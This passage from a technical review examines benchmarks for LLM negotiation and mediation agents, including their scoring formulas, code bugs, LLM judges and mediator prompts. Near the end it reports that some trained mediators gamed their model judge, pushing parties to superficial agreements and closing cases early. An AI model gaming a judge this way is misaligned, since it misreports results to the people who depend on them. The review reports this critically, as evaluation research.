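The main results in the construction game are five-party success, the share of runs that end on an acceptable package, and six-party success, the share that end on a unanimous one. Two other counts help explain failures. The first is the number of failed runs with an acceptable proposal earlier on, which shows that the company found a deal but did not keep it. The second is the number of proposals below the proposer's own threshold, which shows that the proposer miscalculated or ignored its limits.

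Success rates treat every acceptable package as equally good. To compare packages, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues use the total of the parties' scores, the lowest score and the product of all the scores. García and colleagues add the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one party gets everything:

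Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs of scores, counting each pair twice) ÷ (2 × number of parties² × average score)

The two acceptable drug policies from the earlier example, with invented points for three members, show how these measures can disagree.

| Policy | Scores | Total | Lowest | Product | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consultation, one post, committee monitors | 70, 50, 65 | 185 | 50 | 227,500 | 0.07 |
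| Mandatory with discretion, one post, physicians control evaluation | 60, 55, 60 | 175 | 55 | 198,000 | 0.02 |

For the voluntary policy, the three differences are 20, 5 and 15. Counting each twice gives 80, and 80 ÷ (2 × 9 × 61.7) is about 0.07, so the mandatory policy is more equal. Which policy is better depends on what the committee values.

Comparing totals also assumes that a point is worth the same to every party, although the designers simply chose to make each party's scale reach 100. The lowest score and the Gini coefficient depend on the same assumption. The product does not, because doubling all the pharmacist's points would double the product for both policies and leave their order unchanged. The Gini coefficient also doesn't reflect how much there is to share, so a policy worth 20 points to everyone would get a perfect score of 0.

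García and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.14 for GPT-4o mini's final packages when all parties compromised, and 0.27 in the greedy version of the game. None of the greedy runs ended on an acceptable package, so the 0.27 describes the inequality of proposals that would have failed, leaving each party with its fallback.

The same team counted 62 of the original game's 77 acceptable packages as Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. They conclude that agents have almost no room for improvement once they reach an acceptable package, but this is true only of improvements that leave no party worse off. The average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across the acceptable packages, so a committee that wanted the highest total could still have a lot to gain.

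### Errors in the scoring program

The count of 77 comes from a correction to the original code by García and colleagues, but the published points support the other two teams' count of 55.

Other faults affect the success rates directly. The original script cuts the company's threshold by 10 points. In one transcript, the cities and the ministry support a package worth 54 points to the company and 47 to the Green Alliance. Both scores are below the parties' actual thresholds, so the package should fail, but the script would count it as a success. Using an abandoned proposal when the final one is unreadable could also inflate success rates.

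García and colleagues found the opposite error. The program ignored the markers around a proposal and searched the public answer for option codes, so a model that described its proposal in ordinary words could lose credit for an acceptable deal.

Abdelnabi and colleagues write that a package must exceed a party's threshold, but their code accepts an equal score in some places and not in others. This affects the company's best package, which gives the ministry exactly its threshold of 65 points and passes only if an equal score counts. García and colleagues report that correcting the inconsistency changed few models' results.

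The measure of leaked secrets has a more basic problem, because missing markers can expose an agent's private text. García and colleagues counted these formatting failures and also had GPT-4o mini check for revealed scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, 46 percent of answers had a formatting failure, but GPT-4o mini found leaked scores in only 7 percent. The lower figure leaves out private plans that contained no scores, while the higher one includes public answers without a marked proposal, which may reveal nothing. Neither figure measures how often an agent chose to reveal a secret.

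Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed the program to tolerate small formatting mistakes. If it still can't find a public answer, it stops the run and records a failure. They don't think the faults invalidate the original results, and GPT-4 rarely made formatting mistakes. The faults matter more when testing a small model or comparing success rates from different versions of the code.

### Measuring agreement with a model judge

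ProMediate has no points, so Liu and colleagues rely on GPT-4.1 to judge agreement in two steps.

1. **Extracting attitudes.** After each remark, GPT-4.1 writes a short description of the speaker's position on every issue the remark mentions. If the nurse says "I totally agree", the judge looks back to see what the nurse is agreeing with. For an issue that the speaker doesn't mention, the previous description stays in place.
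2. **Scoring pairs.** GPT-4.1 compares the descriptions for two parties and rates their agreement on an issue from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, cooperative tone, and a shared way of making decisions. The average of the five is the pair's score.

The consensus score for an issue is the average of the scores for all pairs. The drug committee has ten pairs and three issues, so scoring every issue at one turn takes 30 pair scores, or 150 separate ratings.

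Only one of the five dimensions is about the terms of the deal. Suppose the physician and the pharmacist both want safer prescribing and discuss it politely, but one insists that consultation be voluntary and the other that it be mandatory. The judge might rate them 0.9 for goals, 0.8 for understanding, 0.1 for terms, 0.8 for tone and 0.6 for decision-making. Their agreement score would be 0.64, although they have not agreed on anything the hospital could put into effect.

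The judge also has little evidence for some of these ratings. In the second step it receives the background and the two descriptions of attitudes but not the remarks, so it has to infer tone from a summary such as "prefers voluntary consultation".

Averaging over pairs can hide who disagrees. If four members agree completely and each has a score of 0.2 with the fifth, the average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.68. The average is the same whether the fifth member is a nurse with a minor objection or a physician whose support the policy needs. ProMediate has no vetoes or thresholds that would distinguish the two.

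The main result, consensus change, is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Liu and colleagues average over ten turns because the score fluctuates. But the starting attitudes come from the parties' private instructions, and spoken positions replace them only gradually. If the physician opens with a milder position than the one in its instructions, the measured agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind.

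Liu and colleagues also calculate topic-level efficiency, the change in agreement on an issue divided by the number of turns that mention it. If agreement on pharmacy posts rises by 0.3 over 15 such turns, the efficiency is 0.02 per turn. A committee that talks at length about a difficult issue before settling it will look inefficient.

### Scores for the mediator

Three further measures in ProMediate concern the mediator.

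**Response latency** is the time between a fall in consensus of more than 0.1 and the mediator's next remark. Liu and colleagues define it as a number of turns, or infinity if the mediator never speaks, but they report it in seconds, such as 15.98 for one mediator and 3.71 for another. These figures are probably turns, since the faster mediator's prompt suggests speaking every five to seven turns, and a delay of about four would fit that. Liu and colleagues suggest that o4-mini's latency is higher because it reasons more carefully, but this explanation works only if the unit is time. It is also unclear how they got finite averages if some values were infinite. If they left those values out, a mediator that ignored most falls in consensus could still appear quick.

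**Mediator effectiveness** is the slope of agreement on an issue over the five turns after the mediator speaks about it, minus the slope over the five turns before. If agreement falls by 0.02 per turn before the mediator speaks and rises by 0.01 per turn afterward, the result is 0.03. But mediators tend to step in when talks are going badly, and some of those talks would have recovered without help, so a fair comparison would need similar low points at which no mediator spoke.

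**Mediator intelligence** is GPT-4.1's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a remark deals with four kinds of problem: differing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. GPT-4.1 averages its ratings for only the kinds that are present.

The correlation between the last two measures was 0.01, so highly rated remarks were no more likely than others to improve the trend. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties reject good advice and that a good mediator sometimes exposes hidden disagreements, which temporarily lowers consensus. Both explanations are plausible, but the measures could also be responsible for the weak correlation. Most ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with the trend, and a slope fitted to five fluctuating scores is unreliable.

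### Scoring an issue only when it comes up

Yun and colleagues designed the judge in SoCRATES to reduce this kind of fluctuation. After a conversation ends, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the whole conversation once for each issue and finds the turns at which a party discusses the issue or changes its position. At those turns it rates agreement from 1 to 5 and notes each party's preferred option. All other turns keep the previous rating. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them over the issues.

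The main measure, consensus gain, compares the end of a mediated conversation with the end of one without a mediator:

Consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without mediator) ÷ (1 − score without mediator) × 100

Suppose that without a mediator the drug committee ends its talks at ratings of 2 on consultation, 3 on costs and 4 on evaluation. These are rescaled to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.5. With a mediator the ratings are 3, 4 and 4, and the rescaled average is 0.67. The gain is 0.17 ÷ 0.5 × 100, or about 33, so the mediator closed a third of the remaining gap.

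Dividing by the gap makes easy and difficult disputes comparable, but it magnifies losses when the parties nearly agree without a mediator. If the committee would reach ratings of 5, 5 and 4 alone, and the total is two points lower with a mediator, the gain is −200. If it would reach a perfect 5 on every issue alone, the formula would divide by zero, so Yun and colleagues use the plain difference. The same two-point loss then counts as only −17 on the same scale. A few large negative values could pull down a mediator's average, particularly with accommodating parties, who are more likely to nearly agree without one.

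SoCRATES also measures timing and the effect of single remarks:

Timeliness = (1 − turns until the mediator speaks ÷ 10) × 100

Effectiveness = (score five turns after the remark − score just before it) ÷ (1 − score just before it) × 100

A mediator that speaks three turns after a fall in consensus gets 70 for timeliness, and one that stays silent for ten turns gets 0. This scoring avoids the infinite values in ProMediate's measure. Any remark counts as a response, so a mediator can score well by talking constantly. A fall counts only if consensus drops by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next. A drop of one rating point on one issue is therefore enough when there are two issues, where it lowers the average by 0.125, but not when there are three, where it lowers the average by only 0.08.

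### How well the judges match people

Liu and colleagues had three master's students in computer science check a sample of 200 extracted attitudes and took the majority view on each. The students judged 83.5 percent correct, 11 percent wrong and the rest doubtful. Most of the errors were positions that GPT-4.1 had made up. An error remains until the party mentions the issue again, so it can distort many later scores. If errors occurred independently, both attitudes in a pair would be correct about 70 percent of the time, and all five members' attitudes on an issue about 41 percent of the time.

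The students also read pairs of excerpts from the same conversation and decided whether agreement had increased or decreased. Their answers matched the direction of change in the judge's scores in 91 percent of 200 cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For mediator intelligence, the students' ratings fell into the same band (low, medium or high) as the judge's in 90 percent of 587 cases. If nearly all the ratings were high, many of these matches could have occurred by chance.

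Yun and colleagues report a much worse result for ProMediate's method. Two trained graduate students, whom the paper calls experts although they are not professional negotiators, rated 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. The researchers then calculated how closely other ratings correlated with the students' ratings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

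| Source of the ratings | Correlation over all exchanges | Correlation at the final exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| ProMediate's method | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| SoCRATES's method | 0.82 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, and 0.82 for about 68 percent. The gap remained large when Qwen3-235B replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, with correlations over all exchanges of 0.42 and 0.79.

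The 91 percent and the 0.37 can both be right. The students only had to say which of two moments in the same conversation showed more agreement. The 0.37 is a correlation, so it also depends on whether the judge gives similar scores to similar levels of agreement in different conversations.

| Moment | Expert rating (1 to 5) | Judge's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation A, early | 1 | 0.6 |
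| Conversation A, late | 2 | 0.8 |
| Conversation B, early | 4 | 0.3 |
| Conversation B, late | 5 | 0.5 |

The judge gets the direction right in both conversations, but the correlation over the four moments is −0.61 because it scores the wrong conversation higher. Random fluctuation can have a similar effect. A judge may reliably detect a large rise over a whole meeting even though its scores fluctuate from one exchange to the next. Yun and colleagues observed such fluctuations with ProMediate's method.

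The two tests also used different material. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on talks among three to six parties, whereas most conversations in SoCRATES have two. Yun and colleagues describe ProMediate's judge as scoring every issue at every turn, relevant or not. The published algorithm, however, keeps a party's previous attitude toward an issue when the party doesn't mention it, although the judge may rate agreement again. If the version in the comparison didn't carry attitudes over in this way, it was weaker than the original.

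The comparison also favors SoCRATES because the experts, like its judge, had to repeat the previous rating whenever an issue didn't come up, so some of the matching scores are copies of earlier matches. Copying can't fully explain the agreement, since the crowdworkers did the same task and reached only 0.33. A fairer test would use conversations from both benchmarks and count only the moments when someone discusses the issue.

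For ProMediate, the human checks are better evidence of whether agreement rose or fell during a conversation than of how much it changed. Consensus change compares two periods of the same conversation, so a judge that scores the whole conversation too high has little effect on the result. But comparing mediators depends on the size of the change. In the hardest setting, consensus rose by 10.7 percentage points with one mediator and 7.0 with another, and a test of direction can't establish whether the judge measures that 3.7-point gap accurately.

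### Judges that also take part

In ProMediate's main experiments, GPT-4.1 is both the mediator and the judge. Any bias toward its own output affects both types of mediator equally when they run on the same model, but it could distort comparisons between models. In a test on one scenario, GPT-4.1 gave its own mediation an average intelligence rating of 4.84, compared with 3.87 for o4-mini and 3.79 for Claude Sonnet 4, but consensus rose slightly more with o4-mini. GPT-4.1 may have written better remarks, or it may give higher ratings to remarks that resemble its own. Human ratings for each of the three models would help distinguish between these explanations.

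In SoCRATES, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, judges the conversations and competes as one of the eight mediators. It came third for consensus gain, so any favoritism toward itself was not enough to put it first. Yun and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B score the same conversations. The average gain hardly changed, from 25.9 to 26.5. The correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.79 for consensus gain and 0.86 for effectiveness, but only 0.41 for timeliness, because that measure depends on the exact turn at which a judge records a fall. Qwen3-235B is also one of the eight mediators, so neither judge was independent of the competition.

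## Mediator prompts

A mediator is an agent with no stake in the outcome and no power to impose one, so it can influence the talks only by speaking. An arbitrator hears both sides and then decides the dispute. A chair runs the meeting and is often a member with a vote. The company in the construction game is a little like a chair, because it opens the talks and writes the final proposal, but it also has points to win. The program that runs a simulation has no stake either, but it only chooses speakers and ends the talks.

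A mediator's prompts consist mostly of advice on when to speak and what to say, and contain no preferences or threshold. In ProMediate, the program consults the mediator before every turn, and if the mediator decides to speak, the parties have to wait. Liu and colleagues built two mediators for this role, a generic one and a social one that draws on theories of mediation.

### The mediator's role in ProMediate

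A general prompt describes the mediator's role in ten guidelines. The mediator should draw out each party's views, give everyone an equal chance to speak, summarize where they agree and disagree, and remind them of their common goal. It should also watch the time, help settle conflicts, keep the tone professional, record agreements, and suggest compromises when the parties are stuck. The tenth guideline is neutrality, meaning that the mediator is there "to facilitate, not to influence the outcome."

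A list of the issues follows the guidelines. The mediator has to check that the parties have discussed each one, remind them of any they have missed, and confirm the terms once they agree on everything. If the physician and the pharmacist spend the whole meeting on consultation, the mediator should bring up the pharmacy posts.

Two of the guidelines are hard to follow. The mediator can't really manage the time, because none of the published prompts includes the number of turns left. And a mediator that suggests a compromise influences the outcome, even if the compromise is fair.

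### The generic mediator's two prompts

The generic mediator's first prompt covers only whether to speak. It describes the mediator as a "helpful assistant in a multiparty chat room" and lists reasons to step in, such as when the conversation has stalled or wandered, someone has a question, or the parties are confused or disagree. The mediator should stay silent if the conversation is flowing well, if it spoke last, or if it is unsure. The model answers yes or no and gives a short reason.

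If the mediator answers yes to the first prompt, it receives a second prompt to write the message. The mediator should balance the parties' perspectives, point out shared goals and deal tactfully with conflict. It may also offer concrete help, such as a summary of possible solutions with their pros and cons.

Both prompts seem to come from an assistant for workplace chats. They call the mediator "Group Copilot", list a lull in messages as a reason to speak, and suggest welcoming anyone who joins the room. In the simulation, nobody joins, and there are no lulls because the program keeps choosing speakers. More importantly, negotiators disagree most of the time, so a mediator could take disagreement as a reason to speak on almost every turn, or consider it normal and hardly ever speak. In the experiments, the generic mediator's average delay after a fall in consensus ranged from 5.64 (probably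 turns) with parties that had no assigned conflict mode to 25.56 with parties assigned the avoiding mode.

### The social mediator's four steps

The social mediator has a separate prompt for each of four steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** The mediator looks for four kinds of breakdown: differing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and failed communication. It has to name the parties and issues involved, or else stay silent. It then rates from 1 to 5 how much it wants to step in, and it goes on to the next step only if the rating is above a set threshold.
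2. **Thoughts.** It writes several thoughts of fewer than 15 words each, drawing on four styles of mediation.
3. **Scoring.** It rates each thought from 1 to 5 for how well it would deal with the four kinds of breakdown.
4. **Speech.** It turns the best thought into a remark of at most three or four sentences.

Suppose the pharmacist asks a third time for mandatory consultation, and the physician calls the idea an insult. The table gives invented examples of the thoughts each style might suggest.

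| Style | What the mediator does | Possible thought |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | Asks open questions and rephrases statements, but offers no solutions | Ask the physician which part of mandatory consultation feels insulting. |
| Evaluative | Assesses each side's case, predicts what happens without a deal, and may suggest terms | Warn the physician that the board won't accept the present system. |
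| Transformative | Helps the parties understand one another, even if that doesn't settle the issue | Ask both how the two lawsuits affected them. |
| Problem-solving | Produces options and pushes for a compromise | Suggest mandatory consultation, with physicians in full control of evaluation. |

The scoring step ranks all such thoughts by the same four criteria, none of which concerns the terms of a deal. The last thought in the table is part of a package that all three members with invented points would accept, but it gets no credit for that, and a soothing question could easily score higher.

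The social mediator screens its remarks against the same four criteria that GPT-4.1 uses to judge the mediators' skill. This should give it an advantage, but GPT-4.1 did not consistently rate it higher than the generic mediator. The social mediator was rated higher with competing and avoiding parties, and lower with accommodating parties and parties without an assigned mode.

### Instructions that conflict

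The general prompt forbids the mediator to express personal opinions, but the prompt for thoughts tells it to "try to achieve your goal and express your opinions." Much of that prompt's wording matches the one that generates the parties' thoughts, including a request for a "persona level", although the mediator has no persona. The scoring prompt also encourages opinions by giving generic thoughts lower ratings than "personally meaningful" ones. Only the speech prompt again asks for neutrality, by telling the mediator not to have a strong personal opinion. A thought that favors mandatory consultation could therefore score highest and reach the committee in milder words.

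The instructions on timing also conflict. The mediator should wait until it has full evidence of a breakdown, but ideally it should speak every five to seven turns. If agreement collapses one turn after the mediator last spoke, this spacing discourages a quick response, even though ProMediate's latency measure gives higher scores to quick responses.

The rhythm may also explain the social mediator's good results on that measure. A program that spoke every six turns without reading the conversation would respond to a randomly timed fall after 3.5 turns on average. The social mediator's averages were between 3.00 and 5.69 turns, so its speed doesn't show that it noticed the falls. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the ProMediate paper, describes ProMediate's mediator as speaking "at fixed, predetermined intervals".

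Silent parties are another difficulty, because under the guidelines the mediator should wait until all parties have spoken but also treat a party's long silence as a breakdown that calls for a remark. Satisfied parties in ProMediate tend to fall silent, so both guidelines can easily apply at once. The mediator also has to summarize periodically without repeating what others have said.

When a mediator prompt contains contradictory instructions, a capable model can often find a sensible compromise, but different models may find different ones. Comparing mediators then partly measures how each model resolves the contradiction.

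### What a mediator can see

In SoCRATES, the mediator reads the background, the issues and options, and the conversation so far. Yun and colleagues hide every party's private instructions from it, including goals, fallbacks and weights. ProMediate's mediator prompts have no place for private instructions either. In both benchmarks, the mediator has to infer from the conversation what each party wants and would refuse.

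SoCRATES uses one mediator prompt for deciding when to speak and another for deciding what to say. Both resemble the generic mediator's prompts. The program passes the reasoning from the first prompt to the second, so the mediator's remark can address the problem that led it to speak. Neither prompt includes an instruction to stay neutral, a check that every issue has come up, or a limit on how often to speak.

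In *CC-Mediation* (2026), a benchmark of disputes between people from different cultures, the simplest mediator is a model that reads the entire conversation, picks the best turn to intervene and writes one remark for it. This tests whether a model can identify the right moment in hindsight. Mediating a live meeting is harder, because the mediator has to act before it is clear whether a tense exchange will pass without help.

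A mediator can also gather information by talking to each party alone, as the system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) does with people before they meet. On the drug committee, the physician might admit in private that they would accept mandatory consultation if physicians kept full control of evaluation. The mediator would then know that a deal was possible, even though the physician might never say so in front of the pharmacist.

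### A mediator that proposes the solution

A mediator with more information can find it harder to stay neutral. In the version of the drug committee with invented points, two packages are acceptable to all three members. The voluntary rule is worth 10 points more than the mandatory one to the physician and 5 more to the administrator, while the mandatory rule is worth 5 more to the pharmacist. A mediator that knows this has to choose which package to mention first, and that choice could determine the outcome. It could ask questions instead, but then the committee might not find either package.

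In AgentMediation, Chen and colleagues use a five-stage procedure in which the mediator drafts a solution before the bargaining starts and writes the final one when it ends. The parties can reject the result, so the mediator is not an arbitrator, but they bargain over terms the mediator has already drafted.

The paper includes a full transcript. A farmer, Jian, was looking after Zhang's sheep when they ate chemically treated corn outside a shed belonging to another villager, Jiang. Thirty-four sheep died, a loss of about 50,000 yuan. The mediator first promises to remain neutral. It then assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to Jian, 30 percent to Jiang and 20 percent to Zhang, and warns that a court might put Jian's share as high as 70 percent and that enforcement could take one or two years. These are typical moves in evaluative mediation.

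The table tracks how much Jiang should pay, in yuan. In each round, the mediator makes a suggestion and the two parties reply. Percentages are converted based on a total loss of 50,000 yuan.

| Round | Mediator's suggestion | Zhang's demand | Jiang's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 17,500 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
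| 5 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

After the second round, the mediator cuts its suggested payment by more than half, to just above Jiang's latest offer. Poverty may be a good reason for a lower payment, but the mediator accepts Jiang's claim of poverty without evidence. If the mediator moves toward whichever party holds out longest, every party has an incentive to keep refusing.

The final solution also raised Zhang's share of the loss to 40 percent, although Zhang had agreed several times to bear 15 percent. Jian's agreed share was 47 percent and Jiang's payment came to 13 percent, so the three shares added up to only 75 percent, and the mediator assigned the remaining 25 percent to Zhang. Zhang had accepted both payments, and the mediator had mentioned the total compensation, but it never pointed out that these amounts were incompatible with a 15 percent share. The mediator also required Jian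 to buy insurance, although Jian had asked to leave that question for later.

Chen and colleagues describe the mediator's interventions in this case as neutral. In a separate test, they had legal experts write hypothetical mediations of 20 disputes and asked experts to compare these with simulated ones. The experts preferred the simulation for stating neutrality in five disputes and the human version in none. For awareness of fairness, they preferred the human version in five and the simulation in two. These results fit the transcript, in which the mediator's promise of neutrality is more convincing than its conduct, but the numbers are small and most comparisons were ties.

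### What the mediators changed in ProMediate

Liu and colleagues ran all six scenarios five times for every combination of mediator and conflict mode. GPT-4.1 played the mediator. The table shows the average rise in consensus during a conversation, in percentage points, across the 30 conversations for each combination.

| Parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
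| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No assigned mode | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that mediation helps most in hard negotiations. This is true in relative terms, since the social mediator increased the rise among competing parties by more than half compared with talks without a mediator. But in percentage points, it added about as much with accommodating parties (3.85) as with competing ones (3.82). The paper combines accommodating and avoiding parties into one easy setting, where the 3.85-point gain with accommodating parties nearly cancels the 4.24-point loss with avoiding ones.

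Avoiding parties did worse with either mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is forming without help. A more specific explanation may be that avoiding parties settle the easy issues and sidestep the contentious ones, while the general prompt requires the mediator to make sure every issue comes up. If the physician and the pharmacist have avoided discussing consultation, a reminder may make them state conflicting positions. That would lower the score, but a hospital that needs a consultation policy might still be better off. Separate results for easy and contentious issues would show whether this happened.

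These are averages of fluctuating scores, reported without margins of error, so differences of three or four points could be partly chance. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the social mediator's design helps, because the social mediator differs from the generic one in its reasons for speaking, its styles and its scoring step, and it speaks more often. Having the generic mediator speak at the same interval of five to seven turns would be a simple test of how much frequency matters.

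How often a mediator speaks may matter a lot, because the social mediator's individual remarks were not more effective than the generic mediator's. With competing parties, the trend in agreement improved by 1.75 percentage points after the generic mediator's remarks and by only 0.59 after the social mediator's. The improvement was also larger after the generic mediator's remarks when parties were accommodating or had no assigned mode.

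The judge's skill ratings don't explain the differences either, since they were unrelated to a remark's effect on the trend. Liu and colleagues suggest that good remarks can expose hidden disagreements, and they cite research on groups that have to go through open conflict before they can work together. If that applies here, agreement should dip after a highly rated remark and later rise above its earlier level. The effectiveness measure covers only the five turns after each remark, so it could miss the recovery. Tracking agreement to the end of the talks would help test this explanation.

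In one scenario, Liu and colleagues also varied the model that played the social mediator. Consensus rose by 9.34 points with o4-mini, 8.99 with GPT-4.1 and 4.71 with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude also played the parties, so the mediator evidently gained no advantage from sharing a model with them. Claude responded fastest to falls in consensus and o4-mini slowest, which is another reason not to treat speed as a sign of quality.

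### How often and when to speak

Yun and colleagues ran eight mediators on 40 scenarios, each under 15 conditions, for a total of 4,800 mediated conversations. The table shows how much of the remaining disagreement each mediator resolved on average, how much effect each remark had, and how often the mediator spoke. The last column gives the median of three runs for the general condition only, in which the researchers leave the scenario unchanged.

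| Mediator | Consensus gain (%) | Effectiveness per remark (%) | Party turns followed by a remark (%) | Gain in the general condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.0 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 20.4 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
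| Solar-Pro-3 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 19.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |

The best mediator closed only about a third of the gap. All eight models are small or open, so this is not a limit for the strongest models of late 2026.

Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and earliest. They had the highest scores for timeliness and the lowest for consensus gain. Speaking less was not enough to produce a high gain, since Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V3.2 spoke about equally often but DeepSeek's gain was roughly 50% larger. The four mediators with the most effective remarks also had the four highest gains.

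The best time for the mediator to speak depended on the condition. When the parties were emotional or took a difficult posture, such as competing, the mediator's remarks helped most early in the conversation. Yun and colleagues explain that a mediator has to calm the parties before their positions harden. With three parties or a long history, later remarks worked better, perhaps because there was more to summarize. A fixed rhythm like the one in ProMediate's prompt can't adapt to these differences.

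Liu, Kuo and colleagues had a model learn rules for a similar role from conversations between people. Under the resulting instructions, the mediator should stay silent during rapid exchanges, wait when one participant has asked another a question, and ask one person a single focused question instead of suggesting numbers that might steer the group. With real groups, the mediator using these instructions took 24.7 percent fewer turns than mediators with hand-written prompts, and the outcomes were not significantly different.

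### Where the mediators in SoCRATES lost ground

The gains also varied with the subject of the dispute, averaging 41.3 percent for commercial transactions, 35.6 percent for healthcare and 16.6 percent for conflicts within an organization. The drug committee would fit either of the last two categories. With only five scenarios in each category, a few unusual disputes could account for much of the difference.

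Changing the parties' posture had the largest effect. Depending on the mediator, consensus gain was 18.9 to 64.1 points lower than in the general condition with competing parties, and 13.8 to 66.8 points lower with accommodating ones. Every mediator did worse when both parties were emotionally reactive. Cultural profiles made the least difference, but gains tended to shrink as the profiles moved away from American norms. Adding a third party reduced consensus gain much more for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 than for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

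It seems odd that accommodating parties are as hard to mediate as competing ones. Yun and colleagues conclude that mediating one-sided conflicts requires a special ability, but the scoring formula could also explain the result, because it magnifies small losses when the parties nearly agree without help. Comparing the plain consensus scores with and without a mediator would show which explanation is right.

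The scenario filter may also exaggerate the losses, because it tested only the general condition. Unmediated runs could turn out better in the other conditions, leaving the mediator less room to improve the outcome. This probably doesn't explain all of the losses. When Qwen3-235B played the parties instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, the three retested mediators again did best in the general condition, although the filter had not used Qwen3-235B.

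The mediators' ranking also depends on the conditions. Qwen3-235B came first in the general condition but fourth overall. The order in the general condition was very similar across the three runs, so chance is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference. A company choosing a model would first need to know what kind of dispute it expected.

### What AgentMediation found

Chen and colleagues measure how outcomes change when the mediator stays the same and the parties or the dispute change. They always include a mediator, so their results can't show whether mediation helps. With no assigned conflict mode, all parties accepted the final solution in 82 percent of cases. The rate fell to 29 percent when one party was competing and to 11 percent when all of them were. It rose to 99 percent when every party was collaborating or compromising.

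Parties sometimes accepted outcomes that didn't satisfy them. When all parties were accommodating, 97 percent of cases ended in success, but the parties rated their satisfaction at 53 out of 100, slightly below the 55 reported by parties with no assigned mode. A mediator judged only by its success rate would have no reason to find out what accommodating parties had given up.

The cause of the dispute also affected the success rate. The researchers rewrote the case summaries to add or strengthen one cause at a time. The success rate fell to 68 percent with outside events such as natural disasters, 47 percent with competition over resources and 36 percent with misconduct. All the rewritten disputes had lower success rates than the originals, perhaps partly because the rewriting made every conflict more severe.

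In 100 of the disputes, Chen and colleagues also removed one stage at a time. The full procedure succeeded in 92 percent of these disputes, compared with 84 percent without the mediator's early draft and 61 percent without the final solution. The drop to 84 percent could be chance. The parties apparently needed someone to write down the final terms more than they needed an early proposal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a less directive mediator.

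To test the effect of expertise, the researchers gave some mediators a tool for looking up laws. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of relevant laws that the mediator cited rose from 30 to 36 percent. The test measured citations, not outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a better-informed mediator settles more disputes.

### Training a mediator to choose its strategy

A researcher can train a separate model to choose the mediator's next move instead of describing a few styles in a prompt. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 972 conversations from published accounts of Chinese mediation cases and labels each of the mediator's remarks with one of 11 strategies, such as seeing the dispute from the other side, combining law with morality, and deliberately leaving open who was right. Mediators make about half of all remarks in these conversations, far more than they do in SoCRATES.

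In their system, a small model picks the strategy and Qwen2.5-7B writes the remark. The researchers trained the small model first on the labeled conversations and then with simulated parties, using a reward based on another language model's rating of how far the dispute was resolved. The table shows how often the system resolved disputes in the test set, about a tenth of the cases.

| How the mediator chooses its strategy | Disputes resolved (%) |
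|---|---|
| At random | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a standard prompt | 75.3 |
| Trained on the labeled conversations | 76.9 |
| Trained on the conversations and then with rewards | 90.7 |

The choice of strategy clearly affects the result, but learning from the human cases barely improved on a standard prompt. Nearly all the improvement came from practice with the simulated parties and the model judge, and the final test used the same kind of parties and judge. Some of the gain may come from learning what the judge rates highly.

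Wei and colleagues saw signs of this when some mediators steered the parties to a superficial agreement and closed the case before addressing all their claims, because the judge already counted the case as resolved. On the drug committee, such a mediator might announce success once everyone had agreed that patient safety is important. ProMediate's simple instruction to check every issue is a sensible precaution against this.

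## Whether the outcome comes from the negotiating

Some of the mediators that Wei and colleagues trained closed cases the parties had not fully settled. An agreement between the parties themselves can mislead in a similar way, because agents may reach it for reasons that have little to do with negotiating. The step from "the agents reached agreement" to "the agents negotiated well" depends on three premises:

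1. The prompts did not dictate the outcome.
2. No agent could have found the deal without talking to the others.
3. The result survives a change of game or model.

Most of the evidence comes from the construction game, where a program can score any package, including one that no agent has discussed.

### Instructions to agree

Every party in the construction game reads in its opening prompt that any deal above its threshold is better than no deal. The instructions for each turn repeat the message. The versions that García and colleagues published tell the agent to aim for a balanced agreement, show flexibility, empathize with the others and look for a win-win solution. The last guideline adds that reaching an agreement is "very important for you", provided the agent's minimum score is met.

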